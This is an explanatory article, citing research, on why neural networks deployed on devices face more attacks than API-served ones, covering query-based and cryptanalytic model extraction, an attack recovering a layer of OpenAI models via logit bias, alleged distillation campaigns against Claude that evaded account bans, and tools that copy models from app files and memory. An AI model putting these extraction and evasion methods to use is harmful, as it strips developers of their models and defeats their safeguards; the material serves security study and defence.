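# Why running neural networks on devices exposes them to more attacks than offering them through an API

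## What changes when a neural network runs on a device instead of behind an API?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a reply. During training, an algorithm adjusts a set of numbers in the network, called weights, over many examples until the outputs are good enough. Afterwards the weights usually stay fixed, and each run on a new input is called an inference. The weights and the architecture (how many layers the network has, how large they are and how they connect) determine its answers, so anyone who has both can reproduce the network.

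A company can keep a trained network on its own servers and offer it through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send an input over the internet and get back an output. Or it can ship the network inside a phone, camera, car or sensor to run locally, which researchers call on-device, embedded or edge deployment. An outsider who uses an API sees only inputs and outputs, while one who holds a device also has the weights, the code that uses them and the circuits that do the arithmetic, however well the maker has hidden them.

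### Where networks run

Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, put a complete network on a microcontroller, a cheap single-chip computer like those in household appliances. The chip measured 3 by 2.5 millimetres, ran at 8 MHz and had 128 kilobytes of flash memory. The network had 50 inputs, a hidden layer of 10 neurons and 620 trainable parameters, and it recognised 92% of the handwritten digits in the test set correctly.

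The core of such a program is a short loop. The processor loads an input value, loads the matching weight from flash memory, multiplies the two and adds the product to a running total. After processing all of a neuron's inputs, it applies a simple function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. Each inference therefore moves every weight in this network from memory to the processor, at times that someone who knows the code can predict. An attacker beside the chip can try to measure or disturb these transfers.

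Larger hardware does the same arithmetic faster. Some chips, including those in recent phones, have accelerators, which are circuits specialised for these multiplications. Some products use FPGAs, chips whose circuits the customer configures after buying them. According to Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a typical model file on a phone holds the network's structure and weights, along with the labels or vocabulary it needs. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, counted 320 model files on a virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1, for jobs such as sorting text messages and deciding when to finish charging the battery.

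Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues (2019), in *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks*, describe the main practical reasons for running networks on devices. The law may forbid a hospital from sending patient data elsewhere. A self-driving car cannot wait for a distant server. Transmitting raw data can use more energy than processing some of it first, and an instrument like the Large Hadron Collider produces data faster than anyone can comfortably store it. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, point out that local inference protects privacy by keeping the input on the device, but also exposes the model to people with physical access.

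### What an attacker may want

Attacks on a network can damage its confidentiality, people's privacy, its integrity or its availability.

Confidentiality means keeping the weights and architecture secret. A competitor who copies them gets the model for far less than the developer paid to train it. Privacy means protecting people's data, both the records used in training and the inputs users supply later. Isakov and colleagues give the example of an attacker who retrieves old voice commands from a home assistant.

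Integrity means the network does its intended job even when someone interferes. Malware can violate integrity by shaping its traffic so that a neural-network intrusion detector lets it through. Availability means users get answers when they need them. A burglar can attack availability by stopping a smart camera from analysing its recordings, so that no alarm goes off.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), notes that researchers tend to use "privacy" more loosely, for the secrets of the model as well as for personal data. Distinguishing privacy from confidentiality is useful on a device because the two can protect people with conflicting interests. The owner of a phone relies on it to keep personal data private, but may also attack the confidentiality of the models inside it.

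### One network, many implementations

*A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a network as an abstract algorithm, written 𝕄, from its physical implementations, written ℳ. One image classifier might run on a microcontroller (ℳ¹), a desktop processor (ℳ²) and an FPGA (ℳ³). All three perform the same task, but their code, memory and circuits have little in common.

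Engineers often quantize a network's weights to save space on the device, which means rounding them to a coarser scale. Dumont and colleagues used 8 bits per weight, which allows 256 possible values. After rounding, the copy on the chip may give different outputs from the original for some inputs.

Joud and colleagues describe two attack surfaces that follow from this distinction. The algorithmic surface belongs to 𝕄, and an attacker can exploit it through inputs and outputs without knowing anything about the hardware. The best-known case is the adversarial example, an input changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network answer wrongly. These attacks are called API-based, even when the target runs in a camera and has no API in the ordinary sense.

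The physical attack surface belongs to ℳ. An attacker can measure a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions while it computes (a side-channel attack), or cause an error in it, for instance with a laser (fault injection). Dumont and colleagues use the broader term "implementation-based attack" for any attack that exploits software or hardware flaws or specific features of the device. By this definition, copying a model file from a phone's storage is an implementation-based attack, even though it involves neither a side channel nor fault injection.

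A network on a device can be attacked through its inputs and outputs, as it can behind an API, and also through its hardware. Joud and colleagues show why this is unusual by comparing it with cryptography. Cryptographers design ciphers to withstand theoretical attack, and a well-chosen one holds up against people who know exactly how it works and can study as many of its outputs as they like. An attacker who wants the key from a bank card therefore has good reason to target the card's electronics. If the manufacturer stops the electronics from leaking, the cipher still keeps the key secret. Neural networks don't have this resistance to theoretical attack, so carefully chosen inputs could fool a camera's network even if the manufacturer shielded the chip perfectly.

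The two surfaces also interact, because stealing a model from a device makes many API-based attacks easier. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system beyond its answers to queries. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture and weights. (Vassilev and colleagues use a stricter definition of white-box that also requires knowledge of the training data, and they call the cases in between grey-box.) A successful theft moves the attacker from black-box to white-box, or close to it.

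Dumont and colleagues observe that until recently most research treated a model as a "pure algorithmic abstraction". This was convenient because such experiments need no probe or laser and their results do not depend on one chip. Side-channel researchers, who did have probes, concentrated on cryptography because for a long time nothing else seemed to need secrecy, according to *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021).

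Researchers have since given physical attacks more attention, though not everywhere. Hommes and colleagues list 17 earlier entries on physical fault attacks against neural networks, one from 2018 and seven from 2025 and 2026. But Vassilev and colleagues name six capabilities that an attacker may have over a predictive model, from control of the training data to query access, and hardware access is not among them.

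### How close an attacker can get

Isakov and colleagues sort attacks by the access they require, from ordinary use of the interface to work inside the chip. Remote queries require the least access. Any customer of an API can send them, and a stranger can send them to a device if it processes what the stranger sends. For example, the weakest attacker that Agyemang and colleagues consider only sends a text message or a picture, which a model on the recipient's phone then examines.

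Other software on the device can also attack the model, whether the user installed it or a criminal got malware onto the phone. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on large language models, stresses that the provider has no control over what else runs on a user's machine. How much the software can do depends on its privileges. On Apple's systems, an ordinary app can run its own models and pass inputs to some of the system's models. An attacker with root (administrator) rights can read every model file. One who has jailbroken the phone, removing the maker's restrictions, can also alter the files.

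Models inside third-party apps are easier to get at. The attacker in *THEMIS* (2025) downloads the app from a store and extracts the model with existing tools, and most developers leave such models unprotected. Large companies also have trouble protecting their models. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), an analysis of one of Google's Android components, describes the model as compromised "with relative ease" once attackers had access to it.

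Proximity means being near enough to measure a running device without touching its circuit board. A visitor or maintenance worker may be that close for an hour.

Possessing the device gives an attacker more access, because they can open the case, read the memory chips and record the signals on the wires between components. Thieves and repairers have this access, as do suppliers and resellers before the product reaches its user. *AttestLLM* (2025) explicitly treats resellers as possible attackers. The user has this access permanently, and so does a competitor who buys one unit. The competitor is perhaps the most difficult case for a manufacturer, because they have unlimited time and no victim who might notice.

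Opening the chip itself takes a laboratory. Dumont and colleagues milled away the packaging of their microcontroller so that a laser with a spot 1.5 to 15 micrometres wide could reach the silicon. Other invasive methods use microscopic probes, chemicals or electron microscopes. Isakov and colleagues describe such work as expensive and often destructive, and say it may use up several devices before it succeeds. That keeps out casual thieves, but is less of an obstacle to a well-funded competitor, who can afford to buy ten devices.

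Higher levels take more effort to reach, but they do not always include the lower ones. A thief with a locked phone may be unable to run any software on it, while malware can run on a million phones without its author having physical access to any of them. The need for physical access can protect individual users. *LLM in the Middle* rates the threat of someone impersonating the user on CVSS, a ten-point scale for the severity of vulnerabilities. The threat scores 6.4 when the model runs on an external server and 5.0 when it runs on the user's device. The score is lower on the device because the attacker must first get hold of it.

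That reasoning works when the target is one person's phone, but much less well when the target is the model, because a whole fleet of devices shares it. Agyemang and colleagues compared 22 model files from iPadOS with their iOS counterparts and found every pair byte-for-byte identical. They also attacked three copies of an Indian-English text-message filter by inserting invisible characters, and all three gave identical outputs. Someone who works out such an attack on their own device can use it on other people's devices.

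### What the operator loses

When a neural network runs behind an API, users can reach it only through the operator. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and countermeasures, includes several defences that depend on this, including query limits, logging, user authentication and trimming the output. When the network runs on a device, these defences become much less effective, and the operator can no longer change or retire the model at will.

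| Control | Behind an API | On a device |
|---|---|---|
| Query limits | The operator caps requests per account | The holder runs the network as often as the hardware allows |
| Logs | The operator can record every input and output | The operator sees only what the device reports |
| Output filtering | The server can withhold confidence scores | Someone who controls the software may read the scores before the app hides them |
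| Account bans | The operator closes the account and access ends | A local model may need no account |
| Immediate updates | One change on the server reaches everyone | Each device has to install the new version |
| Withdrawal of the model | The operator switches the service off | Installed copies can go on working |

A provider can regain some of this control if the device stays online. Apple, for example, delivers some models as separate downloads, though those in the signed system volume change only with the operating system. Even so, old versions persist. Agyemang and colleagues found five compiled models in iOS 12.5.8, a release for phones too old to run current software. Offline devices are even harder to manage. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) warns that they cannot rely on live detection from the cloud, policy updates or revocation, so they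 must enforce rules locally. Once an attacker has copied the model to another machine, none of the six controls applies to that copy.

MITRE accordingly advises developers to consider serving models from the cloud, because edge deployment can increase the attack surface. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) says almost the opposite, that local inference "narrows the attack surface to the device itself". Both can be true, because MITRE's advice concerns the model and the paper's claim concerns the user's data. Data that never leaves the phone can't be intercepted on the network or mishandled by a cloud provider. But the model's owner has moved it from a guarded server to devices where strangers can attack it undisturbed.

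Query caps on the server offer only limited protection. MITRE notes that attackers try to get around them by spreading requests over many accounts or using stolen credentials, and that caps may do little against an attack that needs only a few requests.

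## How can a model be copied through an API alone?

An attacker who has only API access can send inputs, record the answers and use them to build a similar model. Researchers call this model extraction. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two goals an attacker may have, accuracy and fidelity.

A copy's accuracy is how often it gives the right answer, and its fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original, including when the original is wrong. Suppose a spam filter lets through every message that contains a certain phrase. A competitor who wants a good spam filter would rather not copy this mistake, but a spammer who wants a private copy to practise on would, because then a message that gets past the copy will also get past the real filter.

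A copy with perfect fidelity gives the same output as the original for every possible input, and researchers call it functionally equivalent.

### Solving for the weights

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) starts with logistic regression, which amounts to a single neuron. The model adds a constant, called the bias, to the weighted sum of its inputs and converts the total into a probability. The conversion formula is public and reversible, so anyone who sees the probability can calculate the total. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. A model with *d* inputs has *d* weights and one bias, so *d* + 1 queries are enough to solve for all of them.

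Copying a model took 41 queries on average in the tests, and 113 at most. Every copy gave the same labels as the original on all the inputs tested. At Google's prices at the time, an attack would have cost less than ten cents.

The equations for a network with a hidden layer have no such direct solution. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for weights that fitted the answers, using the same kind of algorithm that trains networks. For a network with 2,225 parameters (its weights and biases), 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. But the search can also end at weights that fit the recorded answers imperfectly and do not match the original on other inputs.

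### Training a substitute

With larger networks, attackers usually train a substitute model instead of trying to recover the weights. They collect inputs such as unlabelled photographs, send them to the API, and train the substitute on the answers. According to *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024), they do not always need to know the original's architecture, though knowing it helps the substitute match the original more closely.

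Jagielski and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The original classifier was right 95.8% of the time. Their substitute reached 88.0% accuracy after 250 queries and 93.3% after 4,000. They had a large advantage because they had all the original's training images and lacked only the labels. They also used a training method that learns from unlabelled images.

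The same researchers attacked a classifier with 193 million parameters, trained on a billion Instagram images. They sent it 1.3 million public images and trained a substitute on its outputs. The substitute's top five predictions included the right label 94.3% of the time, compared with 97.2% for the original. But the same kind of network reached 93.7% when they trained it on the public labels for those images, so access to the proprietary model added only 0.6 percentage points.

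Substitutes also have limited fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues considered a hypothetical attacker who had the exact training data and settings of a model that recognises clothes. The attacker's copies agreed with the original on about 93% of test images and 60% of images made of random noise. Training starts from random weights and processes examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. An attacker who needs higher fidelity has to work out the original function directly.

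### Reconstructing a ReLU network exactly

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats copying a model like breaking a cipher, where the attacker chooses inputs and deduces a secret from the outputs. The method works on networks whose neurons use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network's graph therefore consists of straight pieces, with a bend wherever a neuron switches on or off.

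Take a network with one input and one hidden neuron:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x − 6) + 1

The attacker knows this structure but none of the four numbers in it. Queries at x = 0 and x = 1 both return 1, and queries at x = 3 and x = 4 return 7 and 13. The graph is flat at 1 on the left and rises by 6 per unit on the right, and the two lines meet at x = 2. The attacker can write a copy, such as ReLU(6x − 12) + 1, that matches the original everywhere.

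The slope of 6 is the product of the neuron's incoming weight, 3, and its outgoing weight, 2. Queries can't separate these factors, because 6·ReLU(x − 2) + 1 gives the same outputs. In any ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. An attacker therefore can't recover the network's exact weights through an API, but doesn't need them to make a working copy.

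Larger networks require more steps:

1. **Find the bends.** The attacker chooses a straight line through the space of possible inputs and measures the slope at points along it. If the slope differs between two points, some neuron switches between them, and repeated halving of the interval locates the switch.
2. **Measure each bend in every direction.** At a bend, the attacker nudges one input slightly up and down and measures the change in slope. The other neurons' contributions cancel out. If two inputs give changes of 6 and 10, the neuron's weights for them are in the ratio 3 to 5. Repeating this for every input gives all the neuron's weights up to a common factor. The bias follows, because the neuron's total is zero at the bend.
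3. **Find the sign.** In the small example, the flat side shows where the neuron is off. When other neurons also contribute, the graph can slope on both sides, and the change in slope does not show which side is which. In suitable networks, the attacker can calculate two inputs that push only this neuron's total up or down. The push that leaves the output unchanged is towards the off side.
4. **Remove the layer and repeat.** Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its outputs and attack the next layer in the same way. Neurons in deeper layers also cause bends, so the attacker measures many bends and keeps the results that recur. The final layer has no ReLU, and ordinary equation solving recovers it.

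Carlini and colleagues copied a network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 100,480 parameters in less than an hour, using about 3 million (2^21.5) queries. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003.

The attack works only if the attacker knows the architecture, can send any numbers as inputs, and receives the network's raw output, calculated to 64-bit precision.

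### Deeper networks and label-only answers

Finding the signs took Carlini and colleagues exponential time in general, so each extra neuron could multiply the work. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method whose running time grows much more slowly, as a polynomial in the size of the network, and applied it to a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters.

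However, *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) points out that this experiment assumed the attacker had already recovered the weights apart from their signs. In practice, recovering them had failed beyond the third layer. Liu and colleagues fixed several of the problems and ran complete attacks on two networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons. The attacks took roughly 300 million and 930 million queries. They recovered more than 99% of the weights that can affect the output, but the missing weights affected it for about a quarter of inputs. On a network with 16 neurons per layer, the attack failed at the seventh layer.

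All these attacks use the raw output, but many services return only a label such as "cat" or "dog". An attacker can still search for the boundary where the label changes. This boundary is made of flat pieces, and it bends where a neuron switches on or off. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) uses these bends to recover the weights, but its experiments on trained networks needed access to the networks' internals to find each neuron's sign.

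Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, also objected that some neurons are active for almost every input, and that an attacker who ignores even one of them may be unable to continue. Finding an input that makes such a neuron switch off becomes exponentially harder with depth. They proposed recovering the neuron's weights from bends in the next layer instead.

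The same researchers then carried out a complete label-only attack on trained networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) report in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that the attack took about 5 billion queries for the smaller networks and 106 billion for the larger ones. The copies gave the same label as the originals at least 98.4% of the time, but this was measured on random noise rather than on images of the digits and clothes the networks had learned to recognise.

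These attacks need a very large number of queries to copy even very small networks. The larger networks have only about 14,000 parameters each, so the attack used about 7.5 million queries per parameter. Tramèr and colleagues measured a speed of a tenth of a second per query on Amazon's service. At that speed, sending 106 billion queries one after another would take more than 330 years.

Other researchers are relaxing the remaining assumptions. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, guess the width of each layer and look for evidence of a wrong guess during the attack. For example, if the guess is three neurons too wide, three surplus zeros appear in the weights recovered for the next layer. Their method still needs raw outputs. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) extends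 label-only methods to LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network, and speeds up sorting bends by several orders of magnitude. *Normal Alignment* (2026) describes a more accurate way to find signs from labels. These advances mostly reduce the attacker's own computation, but Ito and colleagues still spent nearly all their queries on collecting bends.

### Stealing one layer of a language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) started from the output end of the model instead. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each new token, it calculates a list of numbers called the hidden state, then multiplies this list by a matrix of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. In LLaMA 7B, an open model, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

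Each answer from that model is a list of 32,000 scores, but it depends on only 4,096 numbers. After 4,096 sufficiently different answers, every further answer is a weighted sum of earlier ones. An attacker can therefore find the size of the hidden state by collecting answers until this happens. The answers also reveal the final matrix, except for an ambiguity like the one between the factors 2 and 3 in the small ReLU network.

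Commercial APIs did not return all the scores. OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but its logit bias feature let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers raised four tokens at a time into the top five and compared them with a fixed reference token. They repeated this across the vocabulary to reconstruct the full list of scores.

They tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission, and OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct. OpenAI asked them not to publish the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models. They did not extract the final matrix of the last three models below.

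| OpenAI model | Size of hidden state | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Among other changes, the researchers suggested forbidding customers from using logit bias and seeing probabilities in the same query, because having both makes the attack ten times cheaper.

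The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond this one layer. In LLaMA 7B, the layer holds about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the model.

### Copying frontier models by distillation

Attackers can also imitate a language model by training another model on its answers. Developers call this distillation and routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Most providers are concerned about competitors who do it without permission.

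OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training on ChatGPT's outputs, though without a detailed explanation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. The campaigns focused on reasoning, programming and the use of software tools.

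The three companies had not replied to a request for comment when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

In September 2026, Anthropic made larger allegations, naming seven laboratories and attributing 151 million exchanges to an operation by Alibaba alone, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). That month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the Chinese government was likely aware.

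These figures come from the alleged victim and its government. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them. Outsiders cannot easily check this evidence. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copies improved. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Fox News that the gains were "substantial", but the company could not quantify them precisely.

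### What query limits, coarser outputs and detection achieve

Query limits work best against exact extraction. With a cap of 1,000 queries a day, an attacker could collect the 4,000 answers for the CIFAR-10 substitute in four days, but would need about eight years to make the 3 million queries that Carlini and colleagues used in 2020. For a typical logistic regression, the attacker could make the 41 queries in a few seconds without reaching the cap.

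Attackers can avoid a per-account cap by opening more accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic alleged in February average about 670 per account, over periods that Klein put at weeks to months. Many ordinary customers send that many. A provider could enforce a common limit by pooling records across customers, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues warn that this creates privacy risks.

Returning less detailed outputs makes a model harder to copy but doesn't prevent copying. When Tramèr and colleagues hid the probabilities and returned only labels, their attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries. Hiding only some of the probabilities hinders copying much less. Jagielski and colleagues' Instagram substitute was almost as accurate when it learned from the top five probabilities as when it learned from all 1,000. For exact extraction, *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU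 Neural Networks* (2025), which studies a variant of ReLU, finds that the number of top scores the API reveals does not significantly affect the attack's complexity.

Providers of language models can protect the final layer by removing logit bias or hiding probabilities. They cannot hide the text that a distiller needs, because customers are paying for it. They can withhold the model's intermediate reasoning, but the US agencies say the Chinese companies also used techniques to extract it.

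According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* lists Anthropic's countermeasures, including stricter identity checks for high-risk accounts and systems that look for coordinated accounts.

But attackers find ways around bans. The Hacker News reports that new accounts replaced banned ones, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its copying with unrelated customers' requests. The US agencies describe software that switches automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Klein said there was no immediate "silver bullet". In September, Anthropic attributed more than nine times as many exchanges to Alibaba as it had attributed to all three companies in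 February. Detection can make copying harder and end a campaign early, but the attacker keeps every answer collected before the ban.

### Why the exact weights of large models remain out of reach

None of these methods gives an attacker the full weights of a large language model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues explain why the attacks on ReLU networks do not work on language models. Those attacks need tiny changes to the input, but a language model accepts only whole tokens. Language models also use functions other than ReLU and contain components that the attacks cannot handle. Their APIs return numbers with limited precision, if they return numbers at all.

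Size is another obstacle. LLaMA 7B, which is small for a language model, has about 70,000 times as many parameters as the largest network that Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extracted. Some small networks are also hard to copy exactly. Jagielski and colleagues proved that copying certain networks with 30 neurons per layer would take on the order of 10^24 queries, because these networks respond to only a tiny fraction of possible images, which the attacker has to find. They built the networks for the proof, so the result is a worst case and does not show that ordinary trained networks are as hard to copy.

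Distillation can still capture much of a large model's commercial value, but it produces a different network with its own weights and mistakes. Anyone who needs the original weights has to get them from a machine that stores or runs the model.

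## How can a model be copied from a device's files and memory?

The weights of a phone's model pass through several places. The first is the application package, the compressed archive that a user downloads from an app store. Installing the app puts the model file in the phone's flash storage, where it stays when the phone is off. Some apps download the model after installation instead. To run the model, a program called an inference engine loads the file into working memory. It may then pass the weights to a graphics processor (GPU) or another accelerator.

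An attacker can choose whichever of these places is least protected. *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called Hermes, which recovered whole models from the unencrypted traffic between a computer and its GPU. Attackers seldom need to intercept this traffic, because many model files are stored in readable form.

### Reading the file

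A neural network usually reaches the user as a data file in a standard format, which is easier to interpret than the machine instructions that make up ordinary software. *Breaking SafetyCore* points out that most inference engines are open source, so anyone can look up the format. For example, files for Google's LiteRT engine (formerly TensorFlow Lite) contain the letters "TFL3" near the beginning. The researchers found those letters in a file belonging to SafetyCore, the Android component that detects nude pictures so that Google Messages can blur them.

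The weights in that file were 8-bit integers, but quantization hides very little. The file also contains a scale *s* and a zero point *z*, and anyone can turn a stored integer *q* back into an approximate weight:

w ≈ s × (q − z)

With a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 10, a stored value of 60 represents a weight of 0.02 × (60 − 10) = 1. The researchers rebuilt the network this way and noticed no significant difference from the original. They used a converter called REOM, which converted 92.6% of 244 LiteRT models in *Investigating White Box Attacks for On Device Models*. They could then compute pictures that fool the filter.

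*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2020) measured how many apps leave their models readable. Of the 46,753 Android apps it collected from Google Play and two Chinese stores, it found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. The study's tool, ModelXRay, searches each app's package for model files and calculates their entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the bytes are, on a scale from 0 to 8. Encrypted files look random and score almost exactly 8, while unencrypted models typically score between 3.5 and 7.5.

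The models in 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%) had no encryption. Among apps with models, 26% of those from Google Play protected them, compared with 66% of those from 360 Mobile Assistant, a Chinese store. Sun and colleagues suggest that Chinese developers may be more aware of the risk or more exposed to it.

Nayan and colleagues later ran ModelXRay on about 210,000 Android packages dating from 2020 onwards. They found about 16,500 model files but only 3,000 distinct models, because many apps contain the same ones. They could read and copy about 8,000 of the files (48.81%) and 33.83% of the distinct models without decrypting anything.

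Sun and colleagues counted apps and Nayan and colleagues counted files, but both found that a large share of models had no protection. In the later study, that share rose between 2020 and 2023.

Nayan and colleagues suspect that some developers leave models unencrypted because they lack suitable tools. Most available protections work only with one vendor's products or one machine-learning framework. Decryption time does not explain the problem, since the researchers decrypted a 1-megabyte model in 0.02 seconds on a Pixel 6 phone.

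### Why encrypted storage is not enough

Samsung's Knox and Apple's Core ML can both encrypt model files with AES, a standard cipher. But an ordinary inference engine cannot calculate with encrypted weights, so the app has to decrypt them into working memory before the model runs. Someone who controls the phone can start the app and copy the weights from there, without finding the key or breaking the cipher. An app that downloads the model for each use and never stores it has the same weakness.

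Sun and colleagues built a second tool, ModelXtractor, to test this. It uses Frida, a free program that inserts code into a running app. By default, the tool waits until the app is about to release a block of memory, because by then any model in the block is complete and decrypted. It recognises models by layer names such as "conv1", or by finding a block the same size as the encrypted file.

The researchers tried to extract protected models from 82 apps. They got the model to run in 29 and extracted it from 18 of those (62%, although the paper gives 66%). Developers often buy the same models from the same suppliers, so the 18 successes affected 347 apps.

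Additional encryption did not help. One loan app encrypted its models separately, packed them into an archive and then encrypted the archive. The app had to remove both layers to use the models, and the researchers found the decrypted models in memory. The developers of a malware detector encrypted the list of features that its model examines, but not the model itself. The researchers captured that list after the app decrypted it.

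Competitors have a financial motive to do the same. Sun and colleagues report that the Chinese supplier Face++ charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence to use its models offline. They also found 60 cases in which different companies' apps contained the same licence. One licence appeared in the apps of 12 companies.

Nayan and colleagues had less success with ModelXtractor. Only 27 distinct encrypted models in their collection were in a format it could handle. They tried 10 of these at random and obtained no complete models. Some apps resisted Frida, and others would not run the model without a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country.

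Sun and colleagues met the same obstacles, but their 62% success rate excludes the apps in which the model never ran. Across all 82 apps, their success rate was 22%. At that rate, ten attempts in a row would all fail about 8% of the time, so the later result is only weak evidence that protection has improved.

Nayan and colleagues also tried three research tools that neither read the model file nor copy the decrypted model from memory. They had reproduced published results with all three, but none worked on the models from real apps.

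| Tool | Method | Result on models from real apps |
|---|---|---|
| ModelXRay | Reads model files in app packages | Read 48.81% of files and 33.83% of distinct models |
| ModelXtractor | Copies decrypted models from memory | No complete model in 10 attempts |
| DeepSniffer | Infers the architecture from memory and bus activity | Could not infer the sequence of layers |
| DeepSteal | Recovers bits of the weights by causing memory errors | Did not run, because it supports only four outdated architectures |
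| ML-Doctor | Trains a substitute from queries | Could not load any of the 8 models in its format |

Most of these failures came from incompatible files and outdated hardware requirements. They show that the tools are hard to use on a large scale, but give little evidence about whether a particular model would withstand an attacker who adapted a tool to it. Custom formats can slow such an attacker, though. Huang and colleagues call model stealing "far from trivial" because developers may use their own encryption and frameworks.

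### Using a model without understanding it

A copied file can be useless to someone who doesn't know what input the model expects or what its outputs mean. Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *DeMistify*, avoid this problem by leaving the model inside its app and making the app do the work. Their tool needs no knowledge of the model's format or architecture:

1. **Find the code that runs the model.** On Android, this is usually a compiled library. The tool recognises it from text such as error messages about face detection.
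2. **Find where the app calls it.** The tool traces calls back through the rest of the app to the outermost functions that start the task. These functions normally prepare the input and load the model themselves.
3. **Write a script.** The tool works out the order of the calls and the values they need, apart from the photograph or recording to be analysed.
4. **Run the script.** Frida makes the installed app perform the calls on an input that the attacker supplies.

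This can also get past licence checks. In a finance app with a face-recognition login, the function that starts the recogniser also checks the licence. An attacker can pass the check by calling that function with the licence file already in the app.

Ren and colleagues tested their tool on 1,511 popular apps from September 2021 and reused the models in 1,250 (83%). Custom file formats can stop someone from reading a model, but they did not protect against reuse. The tool worked on 940 of 1,025 apps with custom formats (92%), 274 of 401 apps with plain models (68%), and only 38 of 85 apps with encrypted models (45%). The researchers examined 50 of the failures and traced many to limitations of the software their tool was built on, including Frida.

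The attacker gets a working service but not the weights, and has to keep the app running to use it. However, no operator can cap the queries, so the attacker can collect as many answers as they need to train a substitute model. In 90% of the apps that the tool could reuse, it also returned detailed numerical results from before the app had processed them for display.

### Recovering a model from compiled code

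Some developers turn the whole network into machine code with a deep-learning compiler such as TVM or GLOW. The app then has no model file for ModelXRay to find. But the program still contains the weights and performs the same calculations, so an attacker can work backwards from it to the network, which is called decompiling.

*NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) starts with the compiled function for each layer. In programs compiled by TVM, the function checks that its inputs have the expected dimensions, so those dimensions appear in its instructions. A convolution, for example, takes a block of weights whose dimensions distinguish it from most other operations. When the dimensions fit several operations, a language model identifies the right one from the code.

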